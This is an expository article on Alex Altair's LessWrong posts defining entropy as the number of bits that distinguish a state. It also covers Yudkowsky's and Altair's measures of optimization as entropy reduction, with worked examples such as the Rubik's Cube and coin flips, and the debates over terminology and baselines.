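# Alex Altair's "Entropy from first principles" and optimization as entropy reduction

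## Entropy as the number of bits that single out a state

Entropy appears in several sciences. In thermodynamics it limits how much work an engine can get out of heat. In statistical mechanics it measures how many arrangements of particles would give an object the temperature and pressure it has. In information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, it limits how far a message can be compressed. The formulas look much alike because each takes the logarithm of a number of possibilities or of their probabilities. "Entropy from first principles", a series of posts that Alex Altair began on the forum LessWrong in October 2022, starts from what the formulas have in common. Altair also wanted to use entropy in a theory of optimization, the steering of a system into a small set of outcomes. He describes optimization most briefly as a decrease in entropy.

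Altair is an independent researcher in agent foundations, a branch of AI alignment that looks for a mathematical account of what an agent is, and he leads a small research group called Dovetail. In *My research agenda in agent foundations* he dates this work to the beginning of 2022 and lists a formal definition of optimization as its first problem. He wrote the entropy posts as part of this work because he found the existing textbooks and explainers poor, each concerned only with its own field, as he explains in *Introduction to abstract entropy* (2022). LessWrong's topic page *Entropy* dates that introduction to 20 October 2022. A primer on dynamical systems followed in December, and *Dealing with infinite entropy*, which extends the definition to continuous quantities, followed on 1 March 2023. Altair had also promised posts on where the second law of thermodynamics comes from and exactly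 when it holds, on how the entropies of the various sciences follow from the abstract one, and on the nature of order, as well as the full derivations for the continuous case. Dovetail's list of its work, *Our Writings*, includes both entropy posts but none of these, which seem never to have been published.

### Labels and questions

Altair defines the entropy of a state as the number of bits needed to distinguish it from all the others in a given set. A state, or microstate, is one complete way the system could be, such as the position and velocity of every particle in a box. A macrostate is a set of states that someone groups together, usually because they share an observable property. For example, the six rolls of two dice that add up to seven form a macrostate. A bit is one halving of a set of possibilities, and it need not be located in any particular part of the system. Whether the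 number of balls in a box is odd or even may split the possibilities in half, but the answer depends on all the balls, and removing any one of them changes it.

The definition doesn't use heat, energy, space or time, but it does need an agreed way of describing the states. Entropy is relative to that extent, because swapping the descriptions of two states also swaps their entropies. However, no choice of descriptions can bring the average entropy below a certain minimum. Altair finds this minimum in two ways, which give different numbers.

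One way to single out a state is to label every state with a string of 0s and 1s, using the shortest strings first. There is one string of length 0 (the empty string), two of length 1, four of length 2, and so on. Seven states use up all the strings of the first three lengths. Their label lengths add up to 10, for an average of 10/7, or about 1.43 bits. When the number of states N is one less than a power of two, the average is (1 + 1/N) × log2(N + 1) − 2. For large N, this is close to log2 N − 2.

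The other way is the children's game *Guess Who?*, in which a player identifies an opponent's card by asking yes/no questions. The best question splits the remaining cards in half, so eight cards take three questions, and N cards take log2 N. For seven cards this comes to 2.81 bits, and every card has the same entropy. (Seven cards do not split evenly, so an actual player needs slightly more: two questions for one card and three for each of the other six, or 2.86 on average.)

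| State | Label, shortest first | Answers to yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | 00 |
| 2 | 0 | 010 |
| 3 | 1 | 011 |
| 4 | 00 | 100 |
| 5 | 01 | 101 |
| 6 | 10 | 110 |
| 7 | 11 | 111 |

The short labels can use fewer symbols than there are questions, even though each question halves the possibilities, because a label that arrives whole also shows where it ends. Suppose a player asked for the labels in the middle column one symbol at a time. If the first symbol were 0, the player would not know whether the label ended there, which means state 2, or went on to state 4 or 5. Each question would need three possible answers, "yes", "no" and "all done", but a bit allows only two. Altair calls using this extra information a type of cheating. Whether it matters depends on whether descriptions arrive whole or the receiver has to work out when they are complete.

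Altair's main example is the Rubik's Cube, which has about 4.3 × 10^19 states. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 65.2, so a thoroughly scrambled cube takes about 65 bits to specify. Altair assigns the empty string to the solved cube and the next twelve strings, from 0 to 101, to the twelve states that are one quarter turn away. If those twelve states are instead treated as a single macrostate, its entropy is log2 12, or 3.58 bits.

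Low-entropy cubes are rare because short strings are rare. Fewer than 2^55 strings have under 55 symbols, so however the cube's states are labeled, fewer than one in a thousand can have an entropy below 55 bits. Altair thinks people often look for a deeper explanation, in metaphysics or in the nature of this particular universe, when this counting argument is enough.

The same counting explains why people associate low entropy with order. They give short labels to the solved cube and its neighbors because they care about those states, and they can do so because there are few of them. Any other set of the same size could have had the short labels instead, even one made up of messy-looking cubes. What makes a state orderly in itself is a separate question, which Altair tentatively answers with Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a description of the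 state. A crystal has a short program because the program can describe a small cell and repeat it, while a program for a gas has to give the position of each particle.

### Unequal probabilities

Both methods so far treat all states as equally likely. Suppose instead that a friend picks the card "Susan" half the time. Then "Is it Susan?" is a sensible first question because it halves the remaining probability, even though it may eliminate only one card. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, Susan's whole label is 1, and every other label is 0 followed by more digits.

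Labels of this kind form a prefix code, a set in which no label is the beginning of another. A prefix code needs no "all done" signal, because symbols that already match one label cannot be the start of a different one. A label of length L rules out every longer string that begins with it, which is a fraction 2^−L of all longer strings, and these fractions cannot add up to more than 1. This limits how many labels can be short. The average length is lowest when each state's fraction 2^−L equals its probability p, so a state with probability 1/4 gets a label of two symbols.

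The general length is log2(1/p), the number of halvings it takes to get from certainty down to an event of probability p. Information theorists call it surprisal. Its average over the whole distribution is the Shannon entropy:

H = Σ p × log2(1/p)

Four cards with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 can be labeled 1, 01, 001 and 000. The average label length is 1.75 bits, whereas four equally likely cards would take 2. A switch that is on in half of all states has an entropy of 1 bit, and a switch that is on in 99% of them has an entropy of 0.08 bits. With N equally likely states, the formula gives log2 N, the same as the game of questions.

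It also accounts for the gap between the two methods. Among the seven short labels, the lengths 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and the Shannon entropy of that distribution is 1.38 bits. This equals the difference between 2.81 and 1.43, so the missing bits are the ones that tell a reader where the label ends. The number of missing bits approaches 2 for very large sets.

Adam Scherlis, who discussed the post with Altair in its comments, added that Shannon entropy is only a lower bound on the average length of a label. A code reaches this bound exactly only if every probability is a power of one half. Two states with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 have an entropy of 0.92 bits, but telling them apart takes one whole symbol. Labeling several draws together brings the average closer to the entropy. A code for pairs of draws averages 0.94 symbols per draw, and longer blocks can bring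 the average arbitrarily close to 0.92.

Negentropy is the maximum possible entropy minus the actual entropy. A 3-kilobyte file that compresses to 1 kilobyte without loss has about 1 kilobyte of entropy and 2 kilobytes of negentropy. For a macrostate, Altair uses the entropy of the whole set of states as the maximum, so negentropy is the number of times the whole set must be halved to reach the macrostate. The twelve Rubik's cube states one turn from solved have a negentropy of 65.2 − 3.58, or about 61.6 bits. If the states are not equally likely, each step halves the total probability instead of the number of states, and a macrostate with total probability P has a negentropy of log2(1/P).

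Negentropy, unlike entropy, depends on the rest of the system. If the number of possible states doubles, every existing state keeps its entropy and gains one bit of negentropy. Negentropy can also stay finite when the number of states is infinite, since a macrostate that makes up a quarter of the whole has 2 bits of negentropy however large the whole is.

### Continuous states

Most physical models use quantities like position, which can take any value in a range. For such a quantity, *Guess Who?* becomes guessing a real number between 0 and 1. Each question still halves the range, but no finite number of questions narrows it to a single point, so every state needs an infinitely long label and has infinite entropy.

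*Dealing with infinite entropy* offers two ways around this. The first treats bits the way mathematicians treat probability. A dart has zero probability of hitting any exact point on a board, so mathematicians work with a density p(x) and add it up over a region to get a probability. To assign bits to a value x, Altair cuts the distribution at the point that leaves half of the probability on each side, and writes 0 if x is on the left or 1 if it is on the right. He then cuts the side containing x in half the same way, and so on. Reaching x exactly takes infinitely many cuts, but getting within any given distance of it takes only finitely many, and fewer where the density is high.

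To get a number that depends on x alone, Altair compares the density at x with a flat distribution of the same height. A flat density of 0.25 covers an interval 4 units wide, and two halvings bring that down to a width of 1. A density of 0.5 takes one halving, a density of 1 takes none, and a density of 2 takes minus one, because the interval is already only half a unit wide. This gives the differential entropy

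h(x) = log2(1/p(x))

which is the number of bits needed to find a range of width 1 around x. The average of h(x) over the distribution is the differential entropy of the distribution as a whole. That it can be negative is a sign that it is no longer a count of bits for one state. It also changes with the unit of length. Switching from meters to centimeters divides every density by 100 and adds 6.64 bits to every h(x), though nothing physical has happened.

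The second way is to let the entropy diverge and watch how it does so. Replace the continuous distribution with n separate points, compute the ordinary entropy, and let n grow. Altair finds that the result always takes the form

H = h + M + lim log n

Here h is the differential entropy, and M is a finite term that depends on how one places the points. The infinity comes entirely from the last term, which depends only on n.

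If 4,000 evenly spaced points cover the range from 0 to 4, a number that could be at any of them takes log2 4,000, or 11.97, bits to pin down. A number known to lie between 0 and 1 can be at only 1,000 of the points, so it takes 9.97 bits. The difference is 2 bits, and it stays 2 bits with four million or four billion points. In Altair's terms, h is 2 for the first number and 0 for the second, while M is −2 for both and cancels. One has to subtract while n is finite and then take the limit, because infinity minus infinity is undefined. Altair compares this to people who live at the top of skyscrapers with no visible ground but can still tell whose roof is higher and by how many stories.

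A reader asked Altair why anyone should believe that the world has infinitely many states rather than a very large number. Another reader replied that nobody has to, because a continuous model is a convenient way to handle a world that is discrete at a scale much finer than any measurement. Scherlis pointed out that physics partly settles what that scale is. Classical mechanics doesn't specify the size of a microstate, so every classical entropy contains an unknown constant. In quantum mechanics, a bound system has discrete energy states that can be counted, and Planck's constant determines the size of each.

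### The dispute over the name

Altair uses "entropy" for the label length of a single state and "average entropy" for Shannon's quantity. Scherlis thought Altair had identified the right abstract idea but applied the name to the wrong part of it. In statistical mechanics and information theory, entropy is the average of log2(1/p) over a distribution, and nobody in those fields calls it "average entropy". Scherlis suggested calling the quantity for a single state "surprisal" or "information".

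Altair answered that an average usually keeps the name of the thing averaged, as an average height is still a height. Scherlis did not think this applies to entropy, because the probabilities enter the formula twice, once as weights and once inside the logarithm. If the two sets of probabilities differ, the result is cross-entropy, a different quantity. The average label length therefore equals the entropy only when the labels fit the distribution. For example, if a player uses the labels 1, 01, 001 and 000 for four equally likely cards, the average length is 2.25 bits, while the entropy is 2 bits.

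Part of the disagreement was a misunderstanding. Scherlis had taken "abstract entropy" to cover only the statistical kinds. Altair meant it to include algorithmic entropy, another name for Kolmogorov complexity, which is defined for a single string without a distribution. He also wanted a quantity for individual states because his definition of optimization would need one. Scherlis apologized for missing the point about algorithmic entropy but still objected to using the word "entropy" for a single state. Altair was open to a new term for the single-state quantity, liked "description length" best, and agreed that most uses of "entropy" concern the average.

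Scherlis has the stronger case on usage. Specialists who apply "entropy" to single strings tend to keep the adjective "algorithmic", as in the title of *A Physical Framework for Algorithmic Entropy* (2026). But the two ideas are closer than the argument over words suggests. In *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2023), Baez holds that Kolmogorov complexity is a special case of the entropy of statistical mechanics, up to a bounded error.

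Nate Soares, another commenter, arrived at the connection by objecting that Kolmogorov complexity considers only the shortest program. He considers a state with five 3-bit programs simpler than a state with one 2-bit program. A machine whose program was chosen by coin flips would produce the first state with probability 5/8 and the second with probability 1/4, for surprisals of 0.68 and 2 bits. When all the programs are counted this way, a state's complexity is a surprisal, and the coin flips supply the probabilities that seemed to be missing.

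Later work in physics supports single-state entropy more firmly than the LessWrong thread could. In *Thermodynamic entropy = Kolmogorov complexity* (Ebtekar 2024), Aram Ebtekar announced a paper with Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind to a mailing list on algorithmic information theory, and he posted about it on LessWrong under the same title in February 2025. Building on earlier work by Charles Bennett, Wojciech Zurek and Péter Gács, they claim that the most principled definition of a physical state's thermodynamic entropy is roughly its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs its microscopic configuration to some fixed precision. This definition uses neither macrostates nor probabilities. Ebtekar recommends it to anyone who uses entropy outside the standard case of very many identically distributed variables.

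*Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (Ebtekar and Hutter, 2023), published in *Physical Review E* in January 2025, proves algorithmic versions of the second law and of Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. It also shows that algorithmic entropy determines how much work can be extracted from an individual state, while Shannon entropy gives only the mean over an ensemble known beforehand. Consider a computer memory that holds the first million binary digits of π. If we treat it as a random draw from all possible memories, it has a million bits of entropy and we can't extract work from it. But a short program generates those digits, so a device that runs the program can clear the memory using almost no energy and then use the blank memory to do work.

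These results also cover some of the subject of Altair's missing post on the second law. They hold when the dynamics preserve volume in the space of states and that space is divided into cells (a coarse-graining) so that the present cell determines the probabilities of the next. In the discussion under the post, Ebtekar remarked that entropy seems to need such a coarse-graining to increase at all. Without one, a program could describe any later state of a deterministic system by giving the starting state, the laws and the elapsed time, and the elapsed time adds very few bits.

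No general procedure computes program length, and the length depends on the choice of programming language, though only up to a constant. That constant is negligible for a box of gas, which has a vast number of bits. But a Rubik's Cube has only 65 bits in all, so the constant could easily be larger than the quantity being measured, and Altair's explicit list of labels is more useful there.

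## Measuring optimization in bits: Yudkowsky's proposal and Altair's version

Counting halvings also gives a measure of optimization. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, proposed it in *Optimization* (2008) and developed it a month later in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Altair's drafts of March 2023 keep the core of the measure and rework the rest. Both writers hold that an optimization process is stronger when it hits a smaller target among all possible outcomes.

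### The size of the target

Yudkowsky's measure needs a preference ordering of the possible outcomes and a way to measure how much of the whole space each outcome takes up. If there are finitely many outcomes, it's enough to count them. The amount of optimization in bits is then the base-2 logarithm of the total number of outcomes divided by the number at least as good as the one achieved. If a puzzle can end in eight ways, reaching the best one is worth log2(8/1), or 3 bits, and reaching the second best is worth log2(8/2), or 2 bits. The worst outcome is worth 0 bits, because any random result would have been at least as good. A process that hits a one-in-a-million target exerts about 20 bits of optimization.

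The count includes the better outcomes because a random draw that landed on one of them would have served just as well. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which is made of very roughly 10^29 atoms. The Corolla isn't optimal, since faster and safer cars are possible, but it is highly optimized because nearly all arrangements of those atoms are worse cars or not cars at all.

Bits from independent systems add together. Two of the eight-state puzzles have 64 joint outcomes, so solving both perfectly scores 6 bits. One reader found this odd, since a machine that solves the same puzzle twice would score twice as high without becoming more powerful. The reader suggested calling the observed number "optimization pressure exerted" and keeping "optimization power" for its expected value over the outcomes the machine tends to produce.

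The number of bits is also a poor guide to effort. Another reader compared two tasks that each require an output of 10 million binary digits. In the first, no two neighboring digits may be equal. Only two strings qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization. In the second, the digits must form an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song. Far more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, yet most people would call this task harder. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks trivial only because a person immediately sees a short program that does it, and that it would be the harder task for someone who could only submit random strings to a tester. He treats the resources a search uses separately, and defines intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains.

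### The switch and the photon

Yudkowsky called his measure the negentropy of a system "relative to a preference ordering". This quantity can rise without violating the second law of thermodynamics, which says that the total entropy of a closed system doesn't go down. His example is a switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. Nobody knows whether the switch is at 0 or 1, and someone forces it to 1. By the second law, one bit of entropy must then go somewhere else, and a single photon of waste heat radiated into space can carry it away.

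Suppose for simplicity that the photon has only two possible states. Before the operation, the photon's state is known and the switch's is not; afterward, the switch's state is known and the photon's is not. There are two possibilities each time, so the physical entropy is 1 bit both before and after. But the ordering depends only on the switch, which is at 1 in half of the four combinations, so the final state counts as 1 bit of optimization regardless of the photon's state.

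Optimization of this kind moves entropy from variables that somebody cares about to variables that nobody cares about. Yudkowsky argues that this works only because preferences leave out most of the universe, and that the second law would otherwise make optimization impossible. Altair's shortest description of optimization, a decrease in entropy, has to be read the same way, since the total physical entropy may well increase while the system moves into a smaller and better set of states.

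### Altair's definitions

Altair's unfinished *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) defines optimization for a dynamical system, a set of states together with a deterministic rule that takes each state to the next. For example, the system could be five particles bouncing around in a box. Each particle has three position coordinates and three velocity coordinates, so 30 numbers describe the complete state. Given those numbers, the rule determines everything the particles will do.

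Deterministic systems pose a problem for any measure based on probability, because the state that the system reaches was certain from the start and nothing improbable ever happens. Altair answers that the probabilities describe an observer's uncertainty. The observer chooses a baseline distribution, which gives the probability of each state if no optimization were taking place. An observer who knows nothing about the system can treat all states as equally likely, while one who knows more can use the distribution with the highest entropy that fits what they know. Altair accepts that there isn't always an objective choice of baseline.

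The other ingredient is a state ordering, which ranks all the states from worst to best. Any two states must be comparable, ties are allowed, and the ranking must not contain cycles. Yudkowsky had illustrated the last requirement with genes. If allele A outcompetes B, B outcompetes C, and C outcompetes A, a population that goes around the cycle isn't optimizing anything. The ordering doesn't measure how much better one state is than another, so it contains less information than a utility function. It also ranks states without regard to what they may lead to.

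The absolute optimization of a state x is

log2(1/P(x))

where P(x) is the baseline probability of a state that ranks at least as high as x. Each bit halves the probability that remains above. A state at the 50th percentile has 1 bit and a state at the 75th percentile has 2.

This is the formula for negentropy from *Introduction to abstract entropy*, applied to the macrostate containing all states at least as good as x. Altair mentions the identity in a footnote, to make precise the idea that entropy and optimization are opposites. If fewer turns from solved is better, a solved Rubik's Cube has the full 65.2 bits. For a cube one quarter turn away, thirteen states are at least as good (the solved state and the twelve states one quarter turn from solved), so it has 65.2 − 3.7, or 61.5 bits.

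Using the set of states at least as good as the one reached, instead of that state alone, has two advantages. It gives better outcomes more bits even when all states are equally likely, whereas the surprisal of the exact state would give the worst outcome as many bits as the best. It also keeps the measure finite in most continuous cases. For example, if all numbers between 0 and 1 are equally likely and higher ones are better, the probability of getting exactly 0.75 is zero, but the probability of getting at least 0.75 is a quarter, so 0.75 gets 2 bits. Only the top value, 1, gets infinitely many bits, which Altair thinks is right because hitting it exactly would be infinitely surprising.

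Relative optimization is the absolute optimization of a later state minus that of an earlier one. If the same baseline applies at both times, relative optimization is positive when the system moves up the ordering, negative when it moves down, and zero when it stays in the same state or moves between tied states.

### Three coins

Altair's worked example is three coin flips, where more heads are better. The eight equally likely states fall into four ranks, because states with the same number of heads tie.

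| Heads | States with this many | States at least as good | Absolute optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 of 8 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 3 | 7 of 8 | 0.19 bits |
| 2 | 3 | 4 of 8 | 1 bit |
| 3 | 1 | 1 of 8 | 3 bits |

The number of bits depends on what fraction of all possible results are at least as good as the one obtained, so it can differ from the number of heads. Three heads in three flips are worth 3 bits, but two heads are worth only 1, because half of all results are at least that good. Ten heads in ten flips are worth 10 bits, and nine are worth 6.5.

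If someone turns coins over until one head has become three, the relative optimization is 3 − 0.19, or 2.81 bits. Stopping at two heads on the way gives the same total, since the first step contributes 0.81 bits and the second 2 bits. The total equals log2 7, as for seven cards in *Guess Who?*, because seven states have at least one head and only one of those has three. The set of states at least as good as the present one has shrunk from seven to one, and its entropy has fallen from 2.81 bits to 0. When all states are equally likely, relative optimization always equals the drop in this set's entropy.

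Altair expects relative optimization to matter more than absolute optimization. One reason is that random states already have some absolute optimization. Three fairly tossed coins, for example, have 0.82 bits of it on average. Altair is uneasy about this and feels that an average state should score zero and the worst state below zero. He compares the quantity to voltage, which is meaningful only as a difference between two points, even though engineers pick one point and call it zero.

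*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) treats zero optimization differently from Altair. It defines an optimizer as a mathematical map that takes a starting distribution over states, a value function and an amount of optimizing power, and returns a new distribution. At zero power the distribution doesn't change, and as power grows without limit, probability concentrates on high-value states. Altair's formula instead scores the one state that actually occurs. The two definitions otherwise use similar ingredients, though Altair's needs only a ranking of states rather than a value function.

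In *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023), Altair also proposes a new meaning for "optimization power". Yudkowsky had used the term for a total, but in physics power is energy per unit of time, so Altair would use it for bits of optimization per unit of time. Plotting the bits over a whole trajectory shows rises and falls that can't be seen in the total. An agent that invests may let its situation get worse for a while to reach a better state later, so a curve that dips before it climbs could indicate that the system contains an agent. For systems that tend to climb anyway, he would subtract the average relative optimization over many starting states.

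### The crater and the rocket

Altair's two running examples take place on an imaginary planet with a foggy atmosphere. In the first, scientists drop many simple probes all over the planet. They expect each probe to stay roughly where it lands, but the probes roll long distances and gather in clusters. The planet turns out to be covered in huge craters. In the second, a rocket carries samples from the planet back to Earth.

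For the probes, lower ground ranks higher in the ordering. If a thousandth of the planet's surface is as low as the crater floors, and the baseline is a uniform distribution over the surface, a probe on a crater floor has about 10 bits of absolute optimization. A probe that landed at the median height started with 1 bit, so rolling downhill added about 9 bits. An observer who already knew about the craters would have expected the probes to end up there and would measure far fewer bits.

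The ordering for the rocket is much coarser. States in which the samples are safely on Earth rank at the top, and all others tie at the bottom, so samples in a rocket ready for launch rank no higher than samples in one that has blown up. For the baseline, Altair suggests treating as equally likely either every place in a volume of space containing both planets or every orbit that passes through the launch site and has the energy the fuel can supply. The arrival is less surprising when the observer assumes more.

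Both systems count as optimizing because they end up in a small, high-ranking part of the space far more often than the baseline predicts. A probe rolls to the bottom almost regardless of how it is built, while the rocket needs sensors, computers and engines that work together, and would not leave the ground without them. Altair uses the measure on both because it does not depend on the mechanism. A reader of the draft suspected that a solar flare would qualify too, and Altair agreed that it probably would. He replied that optimization is a weaker concept than agency and includes balls rolling into basins. Agents are a special kind of optimizer, and he wants to understand the general class first, even though he expects the really dangerous AIs to be agents.

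The best argument for Altair's permissive definition is that it leaves open whether strong optimization requires an internal search. A common definition in AI safety settles that question in advance, because under it a system is an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible options for those that score well on an objective it represents. Altair's definition also makes it possible, at least in principle, to compare the crater and the rocket in bits.

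Altair therefore avoids the phrase "preference ordering", which suggests a mind that holds the preferences. Yudkowsky's measure did not require a mind either, since he allowed the ordering to be implicit and applied the measure to natural selection. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) had also removed the need to separate an optimizer from what it optimizes, by defining an "optimizing system" that contains both.

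Yudkowsky and Altair differ mainly over cases where a simple mechanical explanation is available. Yudkowsky thinks it is useful to speak of optimization only when a process is easier to predict from its goals than from its parts. People who play chess against the computer Deep Blue, for example, can predict that it will win, but not which moves it will make. A coin that always comes up heads can be predicted without attributing a goal to it. By that standard, there is no need to describe a crater as optimizing if its shape is known. Altair would say that the crater does optimize, and that an observer who knows its shape has chosen a baseline that leaves little optimization to measure.

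### Optimized outcomes as evidence

Yudkowsky also concluded that highly optimized outcomes should be strong evidence of an optimization process, because the number of bits measures how surprising an outcome would be without one. A commenter on the post objected that this repeats a common mistake about p-values in statistics. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one by chance, and P(x) is the same kind of probability. The strength of evidence depends instead on the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the actual result is under each of the two hypotheses.

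The commenter gives an extreme example in which everyone knows that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, and the outcome has 10. Chance produces an outcome that good only once in 1,024 tries, but an optimizer would never produce one that poor, so the outcome is decisive evidence that no optimizer produced it.

How strongly a 10-bit outcome suggests that an optimizer was present therefore depends on what we would expect the optimizer to do. The table assumes a large number of finely ranked outcomes.

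| Assumed behavior of the optimizer | Likelihood ratio in its favor at 10 bits |
|---|---|
| Picks at random from the best 1/1,024 of outcomes | 1,024 to 1 |
| Makes 1,024 random tries and keeps the best | 377 to 1 |
| Achieves 10 bits on average, with higher scores exponentially rarer | 54 to 1 |
| Is equally likely to achieve any number of bits from 0 to 100 | 15 to 1 |
| Always achieves at least 100 bits | 0 |

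The values 377 and 54 are also the largest ratios that a 10-bit outcome can yield for any optimizer of the same general type. Each is one divided by the result of a formula for p-values, with p set to 1/1,024. *Empirical Bayes factors for common hypothesis tests* (2023) compares the two formulas, −e(1 − p) ln(1 − p) and −e p ln p. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) recommends the second to researchers who have only a p-value, but warns that it gives just an upper limit on the ratio. Such a limit can show that the evidence is weak, if it is low, but not that it is strong.

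Under a mild assumption, Altair's bits also set an upper limit on the evidence an outcome can give for an optimizer. Suppose the optimizer multiplies each state's baseline probability by a factor that is never smaller for a better state than for a worse one. Then every state at least as good as x has a factor at least as large as x's. These states had a total probability of P(x) at baseline and can have at most 1 afterward, so the factor for x is at most 1/P(x). An outcome with b bits can therefore favor such an optimizer by at most 2^b to 1. Strong evidence is impossible with very few bits but possible with very many, if a plausible optimizer would have produced the outcome.

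The commenter conceded that Yudkowsky's inference works if an optimizer is equally likely to achieve any number of bits. This is the case in the fourth row of the table, where each additional bit doubles the ratio. The inference also needs a prior probability for the optimizer, which Altair supplies in *Draft: Detecting optimization* (2023). A fair coin comes up heads 20 times in a row about once in a million tries, while a coin that always lands heads does so every time. Even if only one coin in ten thousand always landed heads, a coin that produced this run would be about 100 times more likely to be one of those than to be fair. An irregular sequence of 20 flips is just as improbable for a fair coin. But the hypothesis that the coin was made to produce exactly that sequence is one of about a million, one for each sequence, and each has so low a prior probability that it remains unlikely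 even after its sequence comes up.

Altair would set these starting probabilities by program length, so that a target with a short description starts out more probable than one that can only be written out in full. Yudkowsky's post included a similar condition. Some of the evidence is used to infer what a mind wants and how powerful it is, and only the rest can support the claim that a mind is there. Stating the goal must shorten the description of events by more than the length of the statement itself.

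Even strong evidence of this sort is only evidence that something made good outcomes more likely than the baseline did. The clustered probes would provide plenty of it, even though a crater would have caused the clustering. Yudkowsky makes a similar remark about creationists, who are right that shaking a box of atoms would never produce a rabbit, but natural selection accumulates small improvements over billions of years and needs no designer. To tell a rocket from a crater, Altair suggests two other tests. An observer can move the process to a different environment and see whether it still reaches the same goal, or open it up and look for sensors, actuators that respond to them, and some encoding of the goal.

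## Disputes over what is reduced, and relative to what

Altair's group Dovetail acknowledges in *Defining optimization*, on its wiki, that researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of an optimizing system. Critics of measuring optimization in bits dispute which entropy optimization reduces, whether the baseline makes the measure subjective, and whether a ranking of states is enough to measure optimization. They also ask what stops someone from choosing the ranking after seeing the result.

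### Which entropy falls

"A decrease in entropy" can mean at least three things. One is a rise in a state's negentropy relative to an ordering, which Altair's formula measures. The others are a fall in the Shannon entropy of the distribution over states and a fall in the state's Kolmogorov complexity.

A system with eight equally likely states, ranked without ties, shows how far Altair's measure can differ from Shannon entropy.

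| Process | Fall in Shannon entropy | Average absolute optimization at the end | Average relative optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends every state to the worst one | 3 bits | 0 bits | −1.09 bits |
| Moves a known worst state to the best one | 0 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Sends every state to the best one | 3 bits | 3 bits | 1.91 bits |
| Moves every state up one rank, and the best one to the bottom | 0 bits | 1.09 bits | 0 bits |

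A process that always leaves the system in its worst state achieves no optimization, but it removes all 3 bits of Shannon entropy because the observer ends up certain of the state. Moving the system from a known worst state to the best one counts as 3 bits of optimization, even though the Shannon entropy doesn't change, because the observer was certain of the state all along.

The last process in the table is reversible, meaning that no two states lead to the same one. It only shuffles the states, so if it improves some it must worsen others, and the average doesn't change. The microscopic laws of physics are also reversible. In *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, Daniel C, who works with Ebtekar, concludes that an agent can reduce the entropy of only part of the world, and describes three ways to do it.

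Suppose an agent wants to put an eight-state system into its best state without knowing which state it is in. The agent can release the system's 3 bits of entropy into the environment as waste heat, or it can record the original state in a blank memory, whose entropy then rises from 0 to 3 bits. If the memory already holds a copy of the system's state, memory and system together have 3 bits of entropy, not 6, since each determines the other. The agent can use this copy to reset the system, which leaves the total at 3 bits, all of it in the memory.

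In 2021, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, proposed a way to connect optimization to the entropy of a distribution. His method assigns each outcome a probability proportional to 2^u, where u is its utility (a number for how good it is), and labels the outcomes using a code optimized for those probabilities. Each extra unit of utility makes an outcome's label one bit shorter, so maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing the average label length. This average is a cross-entropy, which equals the Shannon entropy of the actual distribution plus a penalty for how far that distribution differs from the one the code is optimized for.

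If the eight states have utilities from 0 to 7, the average label starts at 4.49 bits, of which 3 are entropy and 1.49 are mismatch. Sending every state to the worst one removes the entropy but raises the mismatch to 7.99 bits, so the labels get longer. Sending every state to the best one shortens the label to 0.99 bits. Wentworth's quantity therefore moves in the right direction only because it includes the mismatch as well as the entropy. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a LessWrong post that compares several proposals, confirms that the equivalence is exact but finds it of little use as a measure, because the bits are just units of utility and doubling all the utilities doubles the amount of optimization.

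Wentworth has also suggested a version that uses entropy alone. It attaches random coin flips to each outcome, with more flips for worse outcomes, so that bad outcomes have high entropy. This doesn't quite work, because uncertainty about which outcome will occur also adds entropy. An outcome with two flips has 2 bits of entropy. An even chance of one flip or two is better on average, at 1.5 flips, but it has 2.5 bits, so minimizing entropy would select the worse option.

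In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair suggested Kolmogorov complexity as an objective measure. Responding to a complaint that, if entropy is uncertainty, ice cubes melt because people become less sure of their state, he said that an ice cube has a shorter description than the same amount of liquid water, regardless of what anyone knows about it. He conjectured that a system is being objectively optimized if the complexity of its state is falling, but said he was still working through the math.

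As a general definition, this conjecture runs into trouble with simple cases. Writing a novel onto a blank disk makes its contents more complex, and erasing the novel makes them simpler. Turning a memory of a million 0s into a million 1s counts as a million bits of optimization if more 1s are better, but very short programs can produce both states. Daniel C makes a narrower claim that avoids these problems. A demon that sorts gas molecules has to record where they came from, so its unused memory limits how much more sorting it can do. If the recorded data are compressible, as the digits of π are, the demon can compress them to free up space. This capacity is an objective fact about the memory, but it doesn't determine what the demon will use it for.

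### The world or the observer

Garrett Baker, commenting on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, objected to measuring optimization by how improbable an outcome was. Baker argued that someone who understands an agent's inner workings can predict what it will do, so by this measure its results should seem less optimized to that person. A programmer who knows where their optimization algorithm will end up would have to say that it isn't optimizing.

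Altair answered that the baseline is supposed to leave the optimizer out, so even someone who knows there is one can ask how surprising the outcome would be without it. Baker was not satisfied, and compared the approach to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "there is an atom here" predicts the world. Altair replied that the bits measure optimization but don't define it, just as objects have length but length isn't what makes them objects. On Altair's account, optimization occurs when a system's state moves up an ordering, and the bits express how much has occurred.

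This reply answers part of the objection. Once the ordering is fixed, the choice of baseline doesn't affect whether a state has moved up or down it, but the number of bits still depends on that choice.

Another participant defended the number with the example of a robot that tidies a room. Without the robot, the room would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy, so the robot gets credit for log2 2,048, or 11 bits, when it tidies the room. The observer may know exactly what the robot will do, so these bits don't come from uncertainty about the robot. If the observer becomes more confident that the room would have stayed untidy, and lowers the chance to 1 in 4,096, the robot gets credit for 12 bits.

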